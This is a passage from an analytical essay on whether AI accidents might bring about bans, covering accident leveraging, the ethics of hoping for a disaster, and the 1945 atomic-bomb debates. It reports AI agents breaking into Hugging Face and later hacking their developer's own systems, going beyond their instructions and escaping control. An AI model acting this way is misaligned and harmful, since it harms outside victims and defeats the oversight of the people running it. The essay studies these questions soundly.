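A pause in building more powerful systems, or a treaty that limits them, would bring the climber down or stop her from going higher. Neither gives us reason to expect AI to be more powerful when it first fails, so the climber argument does not count against them. An online commenter on the abstract by Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne made much the same objection, writing that pausing or halting is the central safety measure people are arguing for. That is too sweeping, since many safety researchers work on making models behave better while development continues, but it is true of the people who want binding limits.

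The philosophers do not disagree. They write that their conclusion could support a ban on certain kinds of AI research or restrictions on hardware, depending on how seriously one takes it. Someone convinced by the argument would therefore have a reason to seek a treaty now rather than wait until people have died.

The argument has more force against some of the other steps that companies and governments took in 2026. It applies to the internal controls and outside auditors in the White House accord if they make accidents rarer while the companies race on. If an auditor could stop a company from training a dangerous model, the audit would limit AI development itself. Amodei's proposal to coordinate the pace of progress across the industry would also limit development, provided that the companies really slow down.

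A short pause is harder to classify. Manufacturers might keep making chips and researchers might keep finding better methods during the pause, so that companies advance rapidly once it ends. AI could then be more powerful when it first fails than it would have been without the pause. This is a reason to want a lasting agreement that also covers chips. A government would have to negotiate such an agreement before enforcing it.

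### Counting expected deaths

Simple arithmetic seems to favour an early accident. About 8 billion people are alive today. If an accident kills 10,000 people but lowers the chance that AI will later kill everyone, it could save more lives on average than it takes. The break-even point is

10,000 / 8,000,000,000 = 0.00000125

or 1.25 in a million. If we count only expected deaths, any larger reduction outweighs the accident. For a disaster that killed 4,000 people, Russell's figure for Chernobyl, the break-even reduction is 0.5 in a million. For one that killed 20 million, his figure for COVID, it is a quarter of one per cent. Counting the future generations that extinction would prevent makes all these figures smaller.

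However, an accident could also raise the chance of extinction, for instance by persuading governments to build powerful AI in secret. If it is as likely to raise that chance as to lower it by the same amount, the expected reduction in risk is zero, and the accident still kills 10,000 people.

Suppose we know that an accident will shift the chance of extinction by one percentage point, or 80 million expected lives, but don't know in which direction. If the shift has a 51 per cent chance of being favourable, the accident saves about 1.6 million lives on average. If the chance is 49 per cent, it loses about 1.6 million, on top of the original 10,000 deaths. We don't know enough about how governments respond to disasters to tell 51 per cent from 49. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, distinguishes between risk and uncertainty in estimates of AI catastrophe. Economists often use "risk" when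 the odds are known, as in roulette, and "uncertainty" when they aren't, as in guessing how an accident would affect world politics. A threshold of 1.25 in a million looks easy to pass only if we already know that the accident would help.

The calculation also doesn't compare the accident with other ways of reducing the risk. A treaty campaign that lowered the chance of extinction by 1.25 in a million would save as many lives on average without killing anyone. The low threshold shows that reducing the chance of extinction is very valuable if that chance is real, but it gives no reason to prefer an accident as the means.

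### Accidents that lead to a ban

The direction of the shift depends largely on whether an accident would lead governments to stop the development of dangerous AI. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, treat this as one of humanity's main hopes. They describe four ways we might survive: extremely powerful AI may prove too hard to build, people may ban it, it may have no goal that gives it a reason to destroy us, or we may reliably detect and disable any system that does. Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. If each has a 50 per cent chance of working when the ones before it have failed, the chance of destruction is 0.5⁴, or 6.25 per cent.

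In this model, raising the chance of a ban from 50 to 51 per cent lowers the chance of destruction to 6.125 per cent. That would save 10 million lives on average if destruction meant that everyone died. The true figure is lower, because destruction also includes near-extinction and the loss of human autonomy. An accident that made a ban one percentage point less likely would do the same amount of harm.

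According to Cappelen and colleagues, an accident could help by convincing people that AI is too dangerous to develop and by giving rival governments a *Schelling point*, an option that each can expect the others to settle on. For example, if one capability led to the accident, banning it would be an obvious place to start. To help, the accident must be clearly attributable to AI, and it must be one that engineers could not easily have prevented with a small change.

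The accident must also be large, because small accidents, though likely, probably wouldn't bring about a ban. This is a serious difficulty because large accidents are unlikely. In the paper's example of an accident that would surely be enough, AI kills half of humanity. Those 4 billion deaths equal the expected deaths from a 50 per cent chance of extinction. Even if the survivors kept a ban for ever, someone counting expected deaths could prefer such an accident only if the chance of extinction without it was above 50 per cent.

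The paper cites two encouraging precedents. The fire that destroyed the airship Hindenburg in 1937 ended the development of airships, and nobody has built an American nuclear power plant from scratch since the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. Both are weaker evidence than they seem, because there was another way to cross the Atlantic or generate power. Aeroplanes were about to take over the airships' passengers anyway, and American utilities had begun cancelling reactors years before 1979 as costs rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly than expected. The paper also gives counterexamples. Air pollution kills about 7 million people a year and cars kill more than a million, yet governments have banned neither cars nor most of the machines that pollute. No lesson from an accident has held back a technology for a thousand years, the period the paper considers.

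They nevertheless conclude that preventing accidents can have a hidden downside. In their main example, safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. Because the city survives, nobody steps in to halt development, and in 2040 a more powerful system gets past the old safety technology and destroys humanity. They do not infer that people should let any given accident happen, since preventing it might hardly affect the chance of a ban and would certainly prevent the harm. They recommend *accident leveraging*, which means using whatever accidents and near-accidents occur to push for a ban.

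The example works only if people ignore how close the city came to destruction. Cappelen and colleagues themselves suggest that a near-accident might be enough to bring about a ban. Engineers could therefore save the city and publish evidence of what the system had tried to do. People might find the escape reassuring, as they often do with near misses, but trying to alarm them this way would kill no one.

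In a reply to their critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne say that their proposal does not support causing accidents, or allowing them in any morally important sense. That is true of leveraging as they define it. But *AI Survival Stories* also suggests that people who favour leveraging may have reason to prefer a system that makes companies pay for accidents afterwards to one that requires a licence beforehand, because the pay-afterwards system is less likely to prevent accidents. A government that chose weaker prevention for that reason would be doing more than making use of an accident that happened anyway.

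Some dangers may produce no useful early accident. Vredenburgh (2025), in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, compares them to the gradual weakening of a banking system. While banks have enough cash between them, one that runs short can borrow from the others, so its difficulties don't lead to stricter rules. By the time a failure is serious enough to alarm regulators, the whole system is fragile. If societies come to depend on AI in a similar way, governments might be unable to contain the first accident that frightens them. Vredenburgh recommends monitoring and testing how well the whole system would withstand a shock, as central banks now do with stress tests.

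### Automation as the motive instead

Sterri and Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, agree that humanity may need a ban but doubt that accidents can motivate one. Companies may pass off a small accident as a glitch, a huge one may come too late, and the most dangerous systems may give no warning. The escapes of summer 2026 gave a warning, but none caused as much harm as a ban would probably require. Sterri and Skjelbred also doubt that it is permissible to make serious harm more likely for a benefit that may never come.

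They would rather use anger about lost jobs. If AI replaces workers quickly, many people will lose their jobs at once, and others will see no point in retraining for work that AI might take over before they are ready. Trade unions and small businesses that care little about extinction would then have their own reasons to demand limits on AI, and labour movements could press for them in many countries at the same time. A ban won to protect jobs would also protect everyone from more powerful systems. This depends on jobs disappearing quickly, because if they disappear gradually, new ones replace some of them, governments calm people with small concessions, and workers blame themselves for not having learned new skills.

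Sterri and Skjelbred therefore suggest that, in the short run, people who want a ban might support faster automation and oppose measures that soften its effects, such as labour protections and a universal basic income. They consider this less objectionable than letting accidents happen, because most people accept that a firm may replace workers with machines. But they acknowledge that faster automation could make other dangers worse. Unemployed skilled workers might misuse AI, angry voters might choose authoritarian leaders who are less willing to cooperate, and international tension could lead to war.

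The plan also has a credibility problem, which accident leveraging shares. People who have done nothing to prevent a harm will find it hard to lead the protest against it. Sterri and Skjelbred think the plan would need one group to speed up automation and another to organise the workers, and they are unsure whether the plan, which they have now published, could still work once people knew about it.

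In their reply, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne say they know of no good case in which fear of unrest led to a permanent ban on automation. The Luddites, who resisted textile machinery in nineteenth-century England, failed. The closest thing to a success they can find is a New Jersey law forbidding drivers to pump their own petrol. They also doubt that unrest would spread across borders, since discontented American workers have little influence on Chinese policy. Any country that refused to join a ban would also gain an economic advantage. The more businesses rely on AI, the harder it will be to give up, so faster automation could make a ban less likely.

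So far, AI has not caused the sudden shock that the plan requires. Sterri and Skjelbred cite research by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen as a sign that automation has begun. In an August 2026 update, the same researchers found no widespread displacement, although employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. That gap is a grievance unions can organise around without anyone speeding up automation, but it falls far short of the mass unemployment that might unite workers across the world.

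## Whether it is wrong to hope for a survivable catastrophe

A small early accident may be better than a larger later one when judged by expected deaths, but a person can accept that without wishing for the accident. People express several attitudes towards AI disasters, and some are much easier to defend than others.

### Six attitudes to a disaster

Suppose an AI agent might cut off a city's electricity for a week in midwinter, killing several thousand people. Someone could take any of these attitudes to the event.

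| Attitude | Example | Who has expressed it |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting it | A researcher expects the attack within a year | Hinton, about a similar attack |
| Preferring it to something worse | An executive would rather lose the city than lose everyone | The chief executive whom Russell cites |
| Hoping for it | A campaigner wants the attack to happen so that governments will act | Unnamed people, according to colleagues who object |
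| Being glad of it afterwards | An official thinks it was a good thing, because a treaty followed | At least one commentator, about the harmless attack on Hugging Face |
| Declining to prevent it | An engineer notices what the agent is planning and keeps quiet | No prominent defender, though Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne give a possible reason to prefer weaker prevention |
| Causing it | An engineer gives the agent access to the power grid | No prominent defender |

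If engineers stop the agent an hour before it would have caused the blackout, the researcher learns that her forecast was nearly right. The executive should be relieved if he only preferred this disaster to a worse one. The campaigner who hoped for the attack will be disappointed, though he may not admit it.

This test is harder for the executive to pass than it looks. If he is sure that only a disaster can bring regulation, and that without it the race will kill everyone, then the engineers have removed humanity's best chance of survival and he should be disappointed too. His relief makes sense only if he doubts some part of that reasoning. He has good reason to, because nobody can tell whether such an accident would make extinction more or less likely, while the people in the city would certainly have died.

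Whether someone who calls a survivable disaster the best case is hoping for it depends on the definition of hope. Philosophers traditionally defined hope as wanting something that you think is possible but not certain. By that definition, he probably does hope for the disaster once he has given up on every better outcome. Adrienne Martin, in *How We Hope* (2014), thinks a hopeful person also treats the desire as a reason to picture the outcome, make plans around it and take comfort in it. She describes two cancer patients who join a trial of an experimental drug. Both want a cure and put the chance below 1 per cent, but that chance keeps one of them going, while the other joined mainly to help future patients. In Martin's fuller sense, a campaigner who gets through a bad week by picturing the headlines about a disaster is hoping for it, but an executive who dreads the disaster he calls the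 best case is not.

The remark that "we just have to hope for warning shots" is also ambiguous. It can express a conditional hope that if AI is going to do terrible harm, it will do a little harm first. That hope is hard to object to. A passenger in a plane with failing engines may hope that it comes down on a river instead of a mountain, without having hoped for the engines to fail. The moral dispute is about the unconditional hope that a disaster will happen when it might not have.

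### The case against hoping

Some campaigners for a pause in AI development say they will never hope for a disaster. Their aim is to prevent disasters, so any campaigner who looks forward to the political benefits of one is looking forward to gains from their own failure. They call this callous and think it distracts people from the work of prevention.

Thomas Hurka's *Virtue, Vice, and Value* (2001) helps examine the charge that hoping for a survivable catastrophe is callous. Hurka thinks virtue consists in loving what is good and hating what is evil, each in proportion to how good or evil it is. He distinguishes malice, which is wanting someone's suffering for its own sake, from callousness, which is not minding that they suffer. Other vices, such as selfishness, consist in caring about the right things in the wrong proportions.

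The campaigner who hopes for the blackout is not malicious, because he wants the deaths only for what they would bring about. He need not be callous either, if the thought of them horrifies him. But his concern could easily be out of proportion, because he has worked on the treaty for years and knows the victims only as a rough number. If he lives in London and has been picturing the blackout in a city he has never visited, he can test his concern by picturing it in London, with his mother on the fourth floor of an unheated building. If the hope then fades, he has probably been giving strangers' deaths too little weight.

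Another argument against hoping for a disaster is that most people would be ashamed to explain that hope to the victims. They would have to say, "I knew you were in danger, but I thought people were too stupid to understand until some of them had died." This shame suggests that something is wrong with the attitude behind the hope.

The argument is strongest against people who kept quiet. An official who understood the danger but waited for a disaster to convince others would have no decent answer for the victims. A campaigner who had spent ten years warning everyone who would listen could truthfully tell the victims so, and would only have to explain why he had privately hoped for a disaster.

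The imagined speech also assumes that governments fail to act because people don't understand the danger. Russell's executive thinks the companies are trapped in a race, so he would instead have to tell the victims that the people in charge understood the danger and none of them would stop first. The victims might find this even harder to forgive, although it doesn't insult their intelligence.

People might accept a different justification for hoping for a disaster if they heard it before anyone knew who the victims would be. Suppose an accident that killed 10,000 people were sure to lower the chance of human extinction by one percentage point. For a person picked at random from the world's 8 billion, the accident would add a risk of death of about one in 800,000 and reduce the risk of extinction by one in 100. Everyone would have a selfish reason to agree. But no one can promise that reduction,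 and no one has asked the public to agree. A real accident also would not pick its victims at random. In a blackout, patients on ventilators and people who can't afford a generator would be among the first to die.

A third objection draws on the *doctrine of double effect*, which goes back to Thomas Aquinas. It holds that you may sometimes cause harm as a side effect of doing good, but may not aim at harm as your means. A pilot who bombs an arms factory, knowing that the explosion will kill people who live nearby, may be justified if destroying the factory is important enough. Bombing the same number of people to frighten their government into surrender is not justified, because that plan works only by harming them.

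A disaster that frightened governments into a treaty would work like the second pilot's bombs, because the deaths would persuade them. So an engineer who let the blackout happen for the sake of a treaty would be doing what the doctrine forbids, even though the agent did the killing. But the doctrine is about what people intend, and someone who only hopes for a blackout has no plan to bring it about. To condemn the hope, we would need a further principle, that it is wrong to want something to happen by itself if it would be wrong to make it happen.

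That principle seems too strict. A patient who needs a new heart may not kill anyone to get one, but few people would blame her for hoping that a heart becomes available, although she knows somebody has to die first. Some potential donors will die whatever she wishes, and she hopes that one of those deaths will also save a life. We would feel differently if she hoped for a motorway pile-up, because that would add to the deaths. People can likewise hope that governments will learn from any AI disaster that occurs. Hoping for a disaster that would not otherwise have occurred is more like hoping for the pile-up.

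The last worry is that hoping for a survivable catastrophe weakens the will to prevent one. If Martin is right that hoping involves making plans around an outcome, the hope will probably affect what a person does. A safety engineer at an AI company might half hope for an incident, though she would never knowingly allow one. She makes dozens of difficult judgments every year, such as whether an odd test result justifies delaying a release. If her hope sways two or three of them, she has made an accident more likely without ever deciding to. For a similar reason, courts bar judges from cases in which they have a financial interest, without having to show that the judge is dishonest.

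How much this hope matters depends on the person's job. Most people who talk about hoping for a warning shot cannot stop a particular accident, so the hope can do damage mainly by making them campaign less. A conscientious engineer who notices that she is tempted by the same hope might instead check her work twice. No study seems to have examined these effects.

### The case for tolerating the hope

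The simplest defence is that a hope harms nobody. A farmer who hopes for rain on the day of his neighbour's outdoor wedding does not make it rain. If the hope never affects what he does, it does not harm his neighbour.

Angela Smith's *Responsibility for Attitudes* (2005) explains why this defence is incomplete. If you forget a close friend's birthday, your friend can reasonably feel hurt, even though you did not choose to forget and forgetting may have no further consequences, because people tend to remember what they care about. On Smith's view, we are responsible for an attitude if it reflects our judgments about what matters, whether or not we chose it, and other people may ask us to justify it. A hope for a disaster reflects judgments about how much its victims matter, so the person has to answer for the hope even if it is harmless or came unbidden. Smith's argument leaves open whether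 they have a good answer.

One possible answer is that preferring the lesser evil is rational. Someone who did not care whether AI killed several thousand people or everyone would be far more callous than someone who preferred the smaller number. Hurka's account supports this preference, because hating evils in proportion to how bad they are means hating the larger one more.

That justifies the preference but not the hope. Anyone would rank a third outcome, in which governments limit AI and nobody dies, above the blackout. Hoping for the blackout makes sense only if you believe that this third outcome is out of reach and that the blackout would prevent something worse. Both beliefs are doubtful. Governments protected the ozone layer without waiting for mass deaths, and COVID killed millions without ending gain-of-function research. Someone who thought hard about the politics and still got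 it wrong might deserve little blame. But if these beliefs lead someone to wish for other people's deaths, it is fair to expect them to examine the beliefs more carefully than people usually do in conversation.

Others suggest that campaigners could hope for a policy window, whatever opens it, instead of a warning shot. On this view, they can want politicians' attention without wanting the deaths.

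Hoping for a policy window rather than for the deaths that would open it could be a real change of attitude or only a change of words. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett pointed out that a pilot who bombs civilians to frighten their government needs them only to seem dead until it surrenders, and could be delighted if they all got up afterwards. Few people think this excuses him, since he can make them seem dead only by killing them. Someone who believes that only mass death can open a policy window is in much the same position, so saying that they hope for the "window" makes little difference.

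Someone who thinks that an election, a film or a harmless incident might make governance possible can hope for one of those and work towards it, which nobody can decently do with a blackout. The attack on Hugging Face brought attention and killed nobody, so a person who wanted only attention had reason to be satisfied with it and to use it. Some people thought the attack was too mild to change anything. That prediction may be correct, but they could ask themselves whether they were also a little disappointed.

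### Being glad about the Hugging Face attack

One commentator who followed the affair closely called it highly fortunate that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, because outsiders would otherwise have learned nothing about what had gone wrong inside OpenAI. By his account, models had been training while their agents shared an active message board, which reinforced their bad behaviour. On 19 July a still more capable model hacked into OpenAI's own systems, which he found much more frightening than the original attack.

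People are often glad afterwards that a misfortune happened. Suppose a woman slips on ice, hits her head and has a scan, which happens to show a small tumour that surgeons can still remove. She may say for the rest of her life that the fall was the luckiest thing that ever happened to her, but she did not want to fall and would not advise her friends to fall.

The commentator would presumably have been at least as pleased if an auditor or an employee had disclosed the same failures, so he valued the disclosure rather than the break-in itself. If the attack had shut down a hospital and killed forty patients, calling it "fortunate" would have been grotesque, even if outsiders had learned the same things. He could still have been glad that the failures came to light, but he would have had to say so alongside his regret for the dead. The failures also existed before the attack revealed them.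 If the attack had created the danger as well, there would have been much less to be glad about.

Gladness after a disaster that does kill people is harder to judge. R. Jay Wallace, in *The View from Here* (2013), discusses a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a fourteen-year-old girl decides to have a child. The decision is bad because she could give a child a much better start in life if she waited. Years later she loves her son and cannot wish that she had waited, because then he would never have existed. Wallace thinks her love commits her to affirming the decision but does not justify it. Her happiness also does not give another fourteen-year-old a reason to do the same.

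Similarly, couples could meet in shelters after an AI disaster and have children, and those parents could not wholeheartedly wish that the disaster had not happened. But if governments signed a treaty after the disaster, they could have signed the same treaty without it, so people could be thankful for the treaty and still wish that it had come sooner. And if Wallace is right about the girl, expecting to be glad of a disaster one day would not justify causing it, and it is difficult to see how that expectation could justify hoping for it.

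People who are glad about one incident can also come to hope for the next. The commentator said things might get quite bad before another warning came. This is a good argument for making use of the July attack, but a reader could easily take it as a reason to wish for another attack soon, which might not be harmless.

### Teller, Conant and the Franck Report

In the summer of 1945, some of the scientists who had built the atomic bomb argued about whether killing people with it would help save the world. Unlike someone who hopes for an AI accident, they were discussing a deliberate act by their own government and had some chance of influencing it. But the central claim was much the same, that only a terrible event would make people see the danger.

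*The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued against using the atomic bomb on Japan without warning. Seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory wrote it on 11 June, five weeks before the first test. They thought that every great power had reason to dread nuclear war, so only a lack of trust could stand in the way of an agreement to prevent it. How the world first learned of the bomb would therefore matter a great deal. A surprise attack, they wrote, "may easily destroy all our chances of success" in reaching an agreement, because other countries would find it hard to trust a nation that had built such an indiscriminate weapon in secret, used it suddenly and then proposed to abolish it.

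The Franck Report proposed demonstrating the atomic bomb in a desert or on a barren island, before representatives of all the United Nations. America could then say that it had this weapon, had not used it, and was ready to give it up if others joined in supervising a ban. The report did not rule out using the bomb on Japan later, with the approval of the United Nations and the American public, and perhaps after an ultimatum.

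The report also addressed readers who thought international control was hopeless. It argued that an early attack would start an arms race at once, and that the United States would do better to delay the race until it had a substantial stockpile, in about five or six years. Franck and colleagues thus gave both optimists and pessimists about a treaty a reason to oppose early use, and neither reason depended on pity for the victims.

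Five days later, the Scientific Panel (1945) advising the government on the bomb took a different view. It reported that some scientists expected military use to improve international prospects, because they cared more about preventing war than about eliminating one weapon. The panel, whose four members included Los Alamos director J. Robert Oppenheimer, felt closer to these scientists and could propose no technical demonstration.

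Leo Szilard, a physicist who had served on Franck's committee, then tried to get a petition to the president. In the letter enclosing it, *Petition Request from Szilard to Edward Teller* (1945), he explained that the petition rested on "purely moral considerations". He thought there were many arguments from expediency on both sides, and that a short petition was not the place to settle them.

Edward Teller, later known as the father of the hydrogen bomb, answered with an argument from expediency. In *Edward Teller's Reply to Szilard's Request*, a letter from early July, Teller (1945) said that he had decided to do nothing. He saw no chance of outlawing any single weapon, because the more decisive a weapon was, the more surely countries would use it. He thought humanity's slim chance of survival lay in getting rid of war altogether. That required people to know the facts, which might persuade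 them that they could not survive another war, and he wrote, "For this purpose actual combat use might even be the best thing."

Teller hedged the sentence, and it was not his only reason for refusing to oppose an attack on a city. He also thought that inventing the bomb gave scientists no special right to decide how to use it. He had by then spent years helping to make such an attack possible. He did not say that he hoped for one, but he counted what people could learn from it as a point in its favour.

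James B. Conant, the president of Harvard and a leader of the atomic programme, gave the same idea more weight. His granddaughter, Jennet Conant, writes in *From Triumph to Terror* that his main argument for using the bomb in combat was the need to prove its "devastating strength" to the world, so that countries would see that war had become too destructive. He sat on the committee that advised President Truman about the bomb. In *James Hershberg's Interview* (Atomic Heritage Foundation, 2017), the historian says that Conant recommended targeting a war plant closely surrounded by workers' houses.

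Conant's reasoning is more clearly wrong under the doctrine of double effect than any hope about AI is. He wanted the bomb to end the war as well as to warn the world, but destroying people's homes was part of how it would do both.

Hershberg says that Conant, Oppenheimer and even Szilard wondered whether only the most terrible use of the bomb would forewarn the world. He leaves open whether they believed this or were rationalising something they knew was going to happen. Teller's letter gives some reason to suspect rationalisation. He admitted that he had worked on the bomb because the problems interested him, and that he would have found it a great restraint to stop, so it was convenient for him to think that its use might save humanity. The belief that only a disaster can stop the AI race is similarly convenient for the head of an AI company, because it lets him keep racing. Such beliefs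 may still be sincere, and may be true, but their convenience is a reason to check them more closely.

The two bombs killed more than 100,000 people and frightened the world. In the autumn of 1945, Conant himself asked Harvard's librarian what it would take to microfilm the records of civilisation and bury them in ten places, in case a nuclear war destroyed everything else. The librarian estimated that this would mean copying 500,000 volumes and advised against it, partly because news of the plan would alarm people.

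Fear of the atomic bomb did not produce international control. Hershberg says that within a couple of weeks of Hiroshima, Stalin ordered his advisers to build a Soviet bomb as soon as possible, and that American and Soviet negotiations over control at the United Nations had failed by the end of 1946. Most Americans also opposed sharing atomic secrets with other nations. In polls from late September 1945, about 70 per cent of the public and over 90 per cent of the members of Congress questioned objected to it, according to a history published by OSTI, the US Department of Energy's office for scientific information.

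This record does not prove that Franck's committee was right, because Stalin would have wanted a bomb even after a demonstration on an island, and the talks might have failed anyway. Teller may have been partly right, since no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki and the memory of the two cities may be one reason. But he and Conant had wanted the shock to turn nations away from war itself, and an arms race came first. That should discourage anyone who hopes that an AI disaster will bring rival states together, because few events have been as sudden, as visible or as easy to attribute as the bombings.

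*Martian perspectives* (Wellerstein, 2012) recounts that Teller, in his memoirs about five decades later, wrote that he could no longer really agree with his letter, partly because he no longer thought it terrible to have helped release the bomb. But he also concluded that the scientists should have worked out how to demonstrate it over Tokyo and sent the plan to Truman. Wellerstein adds that they had put enormous effort into making the bombs deadlier and none into working out how to end the war with them without bloodshed. That may be one reason why the Scientific Panel had no demonstration to offer. People who think that only deaths will persuade governments about AI could first find out whether anyone has seriously tried to persuade them without deaths, for instance by letting officials from rival states watch a dangerous model at work in a sealed test.

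## The charge that safety advocates want accidents

Teller counted what people might learn from an attack on a city as a point in the attack's favour, and a hostile reader could easily conclude that he wanted one. Safety advocates who predict that governments will act only after a disaster can be misread in the same way. The charge that they "want" accidents can mean that they hope for accidents, that they exaggerate or even stage them, or that they gain money, status or influence from them. Any one of these can be true without the others. For example, a campaign group may raise more money after a disaster that horrified its whole staff, and a campaigner who secretly hopes for a disaster may still describe every real incident accurately.

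### Wishing for accidents

No prominent critic seems to have accused safety advocates outright of wanting accidents. The closest remark is that "the demand for techno-apocalypses is much greater than the supply", from Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026), an essay on why so many people expect technology to destroy civilisation. But the essay is about people's readiness to believe predictions of doom, and people can be too ready to believe in a disaster they dread.

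The best evidence that some safety advocates want an accident comes from inside the movement. Two advocates have each written that many people have told them they hope for a warning shot. Both object to this hope, and they are more credible because they were admitting something embarrassing about their own side. Neither says what proportion of people told them this. An organiser who heard the remark from 30 of 1,000 supporters could truthfully say that many people had made it. Shocking remarks are also easier to remember than ordinary ones, so the two advocates may overestimate how common they are. On the other hand, some people who hope for an accident presumably keep quiet about it. Some of those who spoke up may have meant only that, if AI is going to do harm, they would prefer a small accident before a larger one.

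There seems to be no survey that asks safety advocates whether they hope for accidents. A direct question would get few honest answers, but pollsters can use a *list experiment*, which doesn't require anyone to admit to an embarrassing view. Half the respondents see four harmless statements, such as "I have written to a legislator", and say only how many they agree with. The other half see the same four plus "I sometimes hope for a serious AI accident". If the first group agrees with an average of 2.1 statements and the second with 2.3, about 20 per cent of people sometimes hope for an accident. Even with 500 people in each group, the margin of error could be about 12 percentage points either way, and it would be hard to find 1,000 willing respondents in so small a movement.

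Leading advocates' beliefs about disasters are also evidence against a widespread wish for one. The website of If Anyone Builds It, for example, predicts that companies would use a disaster as an argument for going faster, and advocates who expect that have little to gain from one.

### Forecasts that sound like wishes

Making a forecast can harm the forecaster, as it did John Houghton, a British physicist who helped lead the scientific work of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. In 1995 he told the Sunday Telegraph that to get a good environmental policy "we'll have to have a disaster". He compared this to safety on public transport and added, "The only way humans will act is if there's been an accident."

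By the 2000s, columnists and bloggers were quoting a different sentence, "Unless we announce disasters no one will listen", and attributing it to Houghton's 1994 book on global warming. The sentence is not in the book, and Houghton denied ever saying it when the Independent looked into it in 2010. The difference matters because the real remark is a gloomy opinion about how people behave, while the false one advises scientists to frighten people and makes Houghton seem willing to invent a disaster.

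*Rebuilding America's Defenses*, published in September 2000 by the Project for the New American Century, a Washington think tank, called for a transformation of the armed forces. It said the change would probably be slow "absent some catastrophic and catalyzing event – like a new Pearl Harbor". A year later, terrorists attacked New York and Washington. Several people connected with the project held senior posts by then, and military spending rose. Conspiracy theorists have quoted the sentence ever since, but they change its meaning by treating it as evidence that the government staged the attacks or let them happen.

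In context, the sentence explained why progress was likely to be slow. People often write such sentences without wanting the event, as Herger did when he predicted an "AI Pearl Harbor". The project's publications did indicate what its members would ask for after a catastrophe, though not who would cause one. The members had been calling for the removal of Saddam Hussein since 1998, so a careful reader in 2000 could have predicted much of their later agenda.

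The words of the executive whom Russell cites are easy to alter because the public has only Russell's recollection of them. Calling a disaster "the best case" also sounds like approval, even if nobody changes the wording.

### Exaggerating or staging them

Accusations of exaggeration come from the right and the left. On 14 September 2026, Trump called himself "the Hoax Buster" and said the hoax was that AI would destroy the world, according to RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026). The next day Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, explained what the president meant. Truthout's *Describing Himself as a “Hoax Buster,” Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns* quotes him as saying "A catastrophe is created" and then "The media gets spun up." Johnson was talking about predictions that everyone would be dead in ten years, though out of context his words sound like an accusation of staging.

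On the left, the technology critic Paris Marx has called the AI apocalypse a "science fictional storyline" that promotes AI companies' products, according to *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (wennerberg, 2026). In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball also blames the industry for imposing the story on everyone else. Both critics accuse companies more than campaigners, and wennerberg, who takes no position on the predictions, presumes that safety researchers believe what they say.

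Some people suspected that the attack on Hugging Face was a publicity stunt. On 23 July Willison (2026) shared a commentary by Martin Alderson, who asked in its title whether this was the first runaway AI agent "or a very bad marketing stunt". A social media user told the journalist Casey Newton that the news was "basically a marketing pitch". In Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, Newton called this ridiculous, because OpenAI had lost control of its models and failed to notice for days, and law enforcement had become involved. In *Natürlich war es kein PR-Stunt*, Weiß (2026) quoted a post in which Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, pointed out that "Our product sometimes goes out of control and commits multiple felonies" is a poor slogan.

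The timing also counts against a stunt. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, OpenAI confirmed its role roughly ten days after the intrusion, when Hugging Face had already reported the break-in to the authorities. A company seeking publicity would be unlikely to conceal its role while the victim asked the police to find the culprit.

Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten that OpenAI would not invent an incident that made it pause training. He added that he would "eat crow" if the company turned out to have needed to rearrange its chips anyway and to have passed this off as a safety measure. His argument also requires that OpenAI could have foreseen the harm to itself. It probably could have foreseen some of it, since hacking another company invites lawsuits and official inquiries. But the argument does not answer the milder accusation that OpenAI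 suffered a real, damaging incident and then described it in a flattering way.

Kate Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, makes that milder accusation well. She objects that OpenAI presented a failure of its own controls as proof of its models' brilliance, though she says it did not orchestrate the breach for publicity. "The apology doubles as an advertisement," she writes. OpenAI also enrolled its victim in a programme for using OpenAI's models in cyberdefence, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Klonick borrows the historian Lee Vinsel's word *criti-hype* for criticism that accepts an industry's grandest claims and so helps to advertise its products.

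Security professionals had the same reaction. Marcus Hutchins called the statement "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second", and Heather Ceylan, head of information security at the software company Box, thought the spin "a little too clean", according to Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* Newton doubts that any advantage from such spin outweighs the risk of a model nobody can control. But the loss of control had already happened when OpenAI wrote its statement, so describing it impressively added no further risk.

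Klonick's account can mislead in the other direction. She writes that the models escaped because "someone left the door open", but she also reports that they found a previously unknown flaw in another company's software, which takes skill. OpenAI could have been careless and its models still very capable. The computer scientist Cal Newport regards superintelligence as a fairy tale, yet he accepts that the attack was real. He compares OpenAI to someone who sends a fleet of experimental self-driving cars onto a motorway, hoping that one will avoid crashing long enough to win a navigation contest.

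Klonick cares about the framing because it affects legislation. A kill switch addresses the problem of a machine that is too powerful, but she thinks the attack calls for mandatory incident reports, independent audits of how companies contain their models, liability for harm to outsiders, and security standards for internal tests. Many safety advocates want most of these too, so the two sides differ less in policy than in rhetoric. But she is right that a law written to stop an escaping superintelligence can miss ordinary failures. The AI Kill Switch Act might do so by exempting structured testing.

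A broader suspicion is that people who test AI for dangerous behaviour find what they look for. OpenAI had told its models to "pursue advanced exploitation using complex attack paths", so it is unsurprising that they tried to hack something. People were alarmed because the models targeted Hugging Face, which nobody had told them to do. The suspicion applies more strongly to published collections of bad behaviour. If a laboratory tries 200 scenarios and describes only the three in which a model misbehaved, readers will overestimate how often it misbehaves.

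Some advocates have exaggerated without a company's involvement. In 2023 The Future Society, a policy group, put the threshold for models that might pose an existential risk at 10²³ training operations, a level that models already in use had passed. This was a misjudged proposal for rules rather than a failed prediction of doom. A writer sympathetic to the movement asked on Twitter for specific predictions of AI catastrophe that had since proved false, and received none that met her standard. Fewer than 10,000 people saw the request, and many shared her views, so this is only weak evidence that such predictions are rare.

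### Gaining from them

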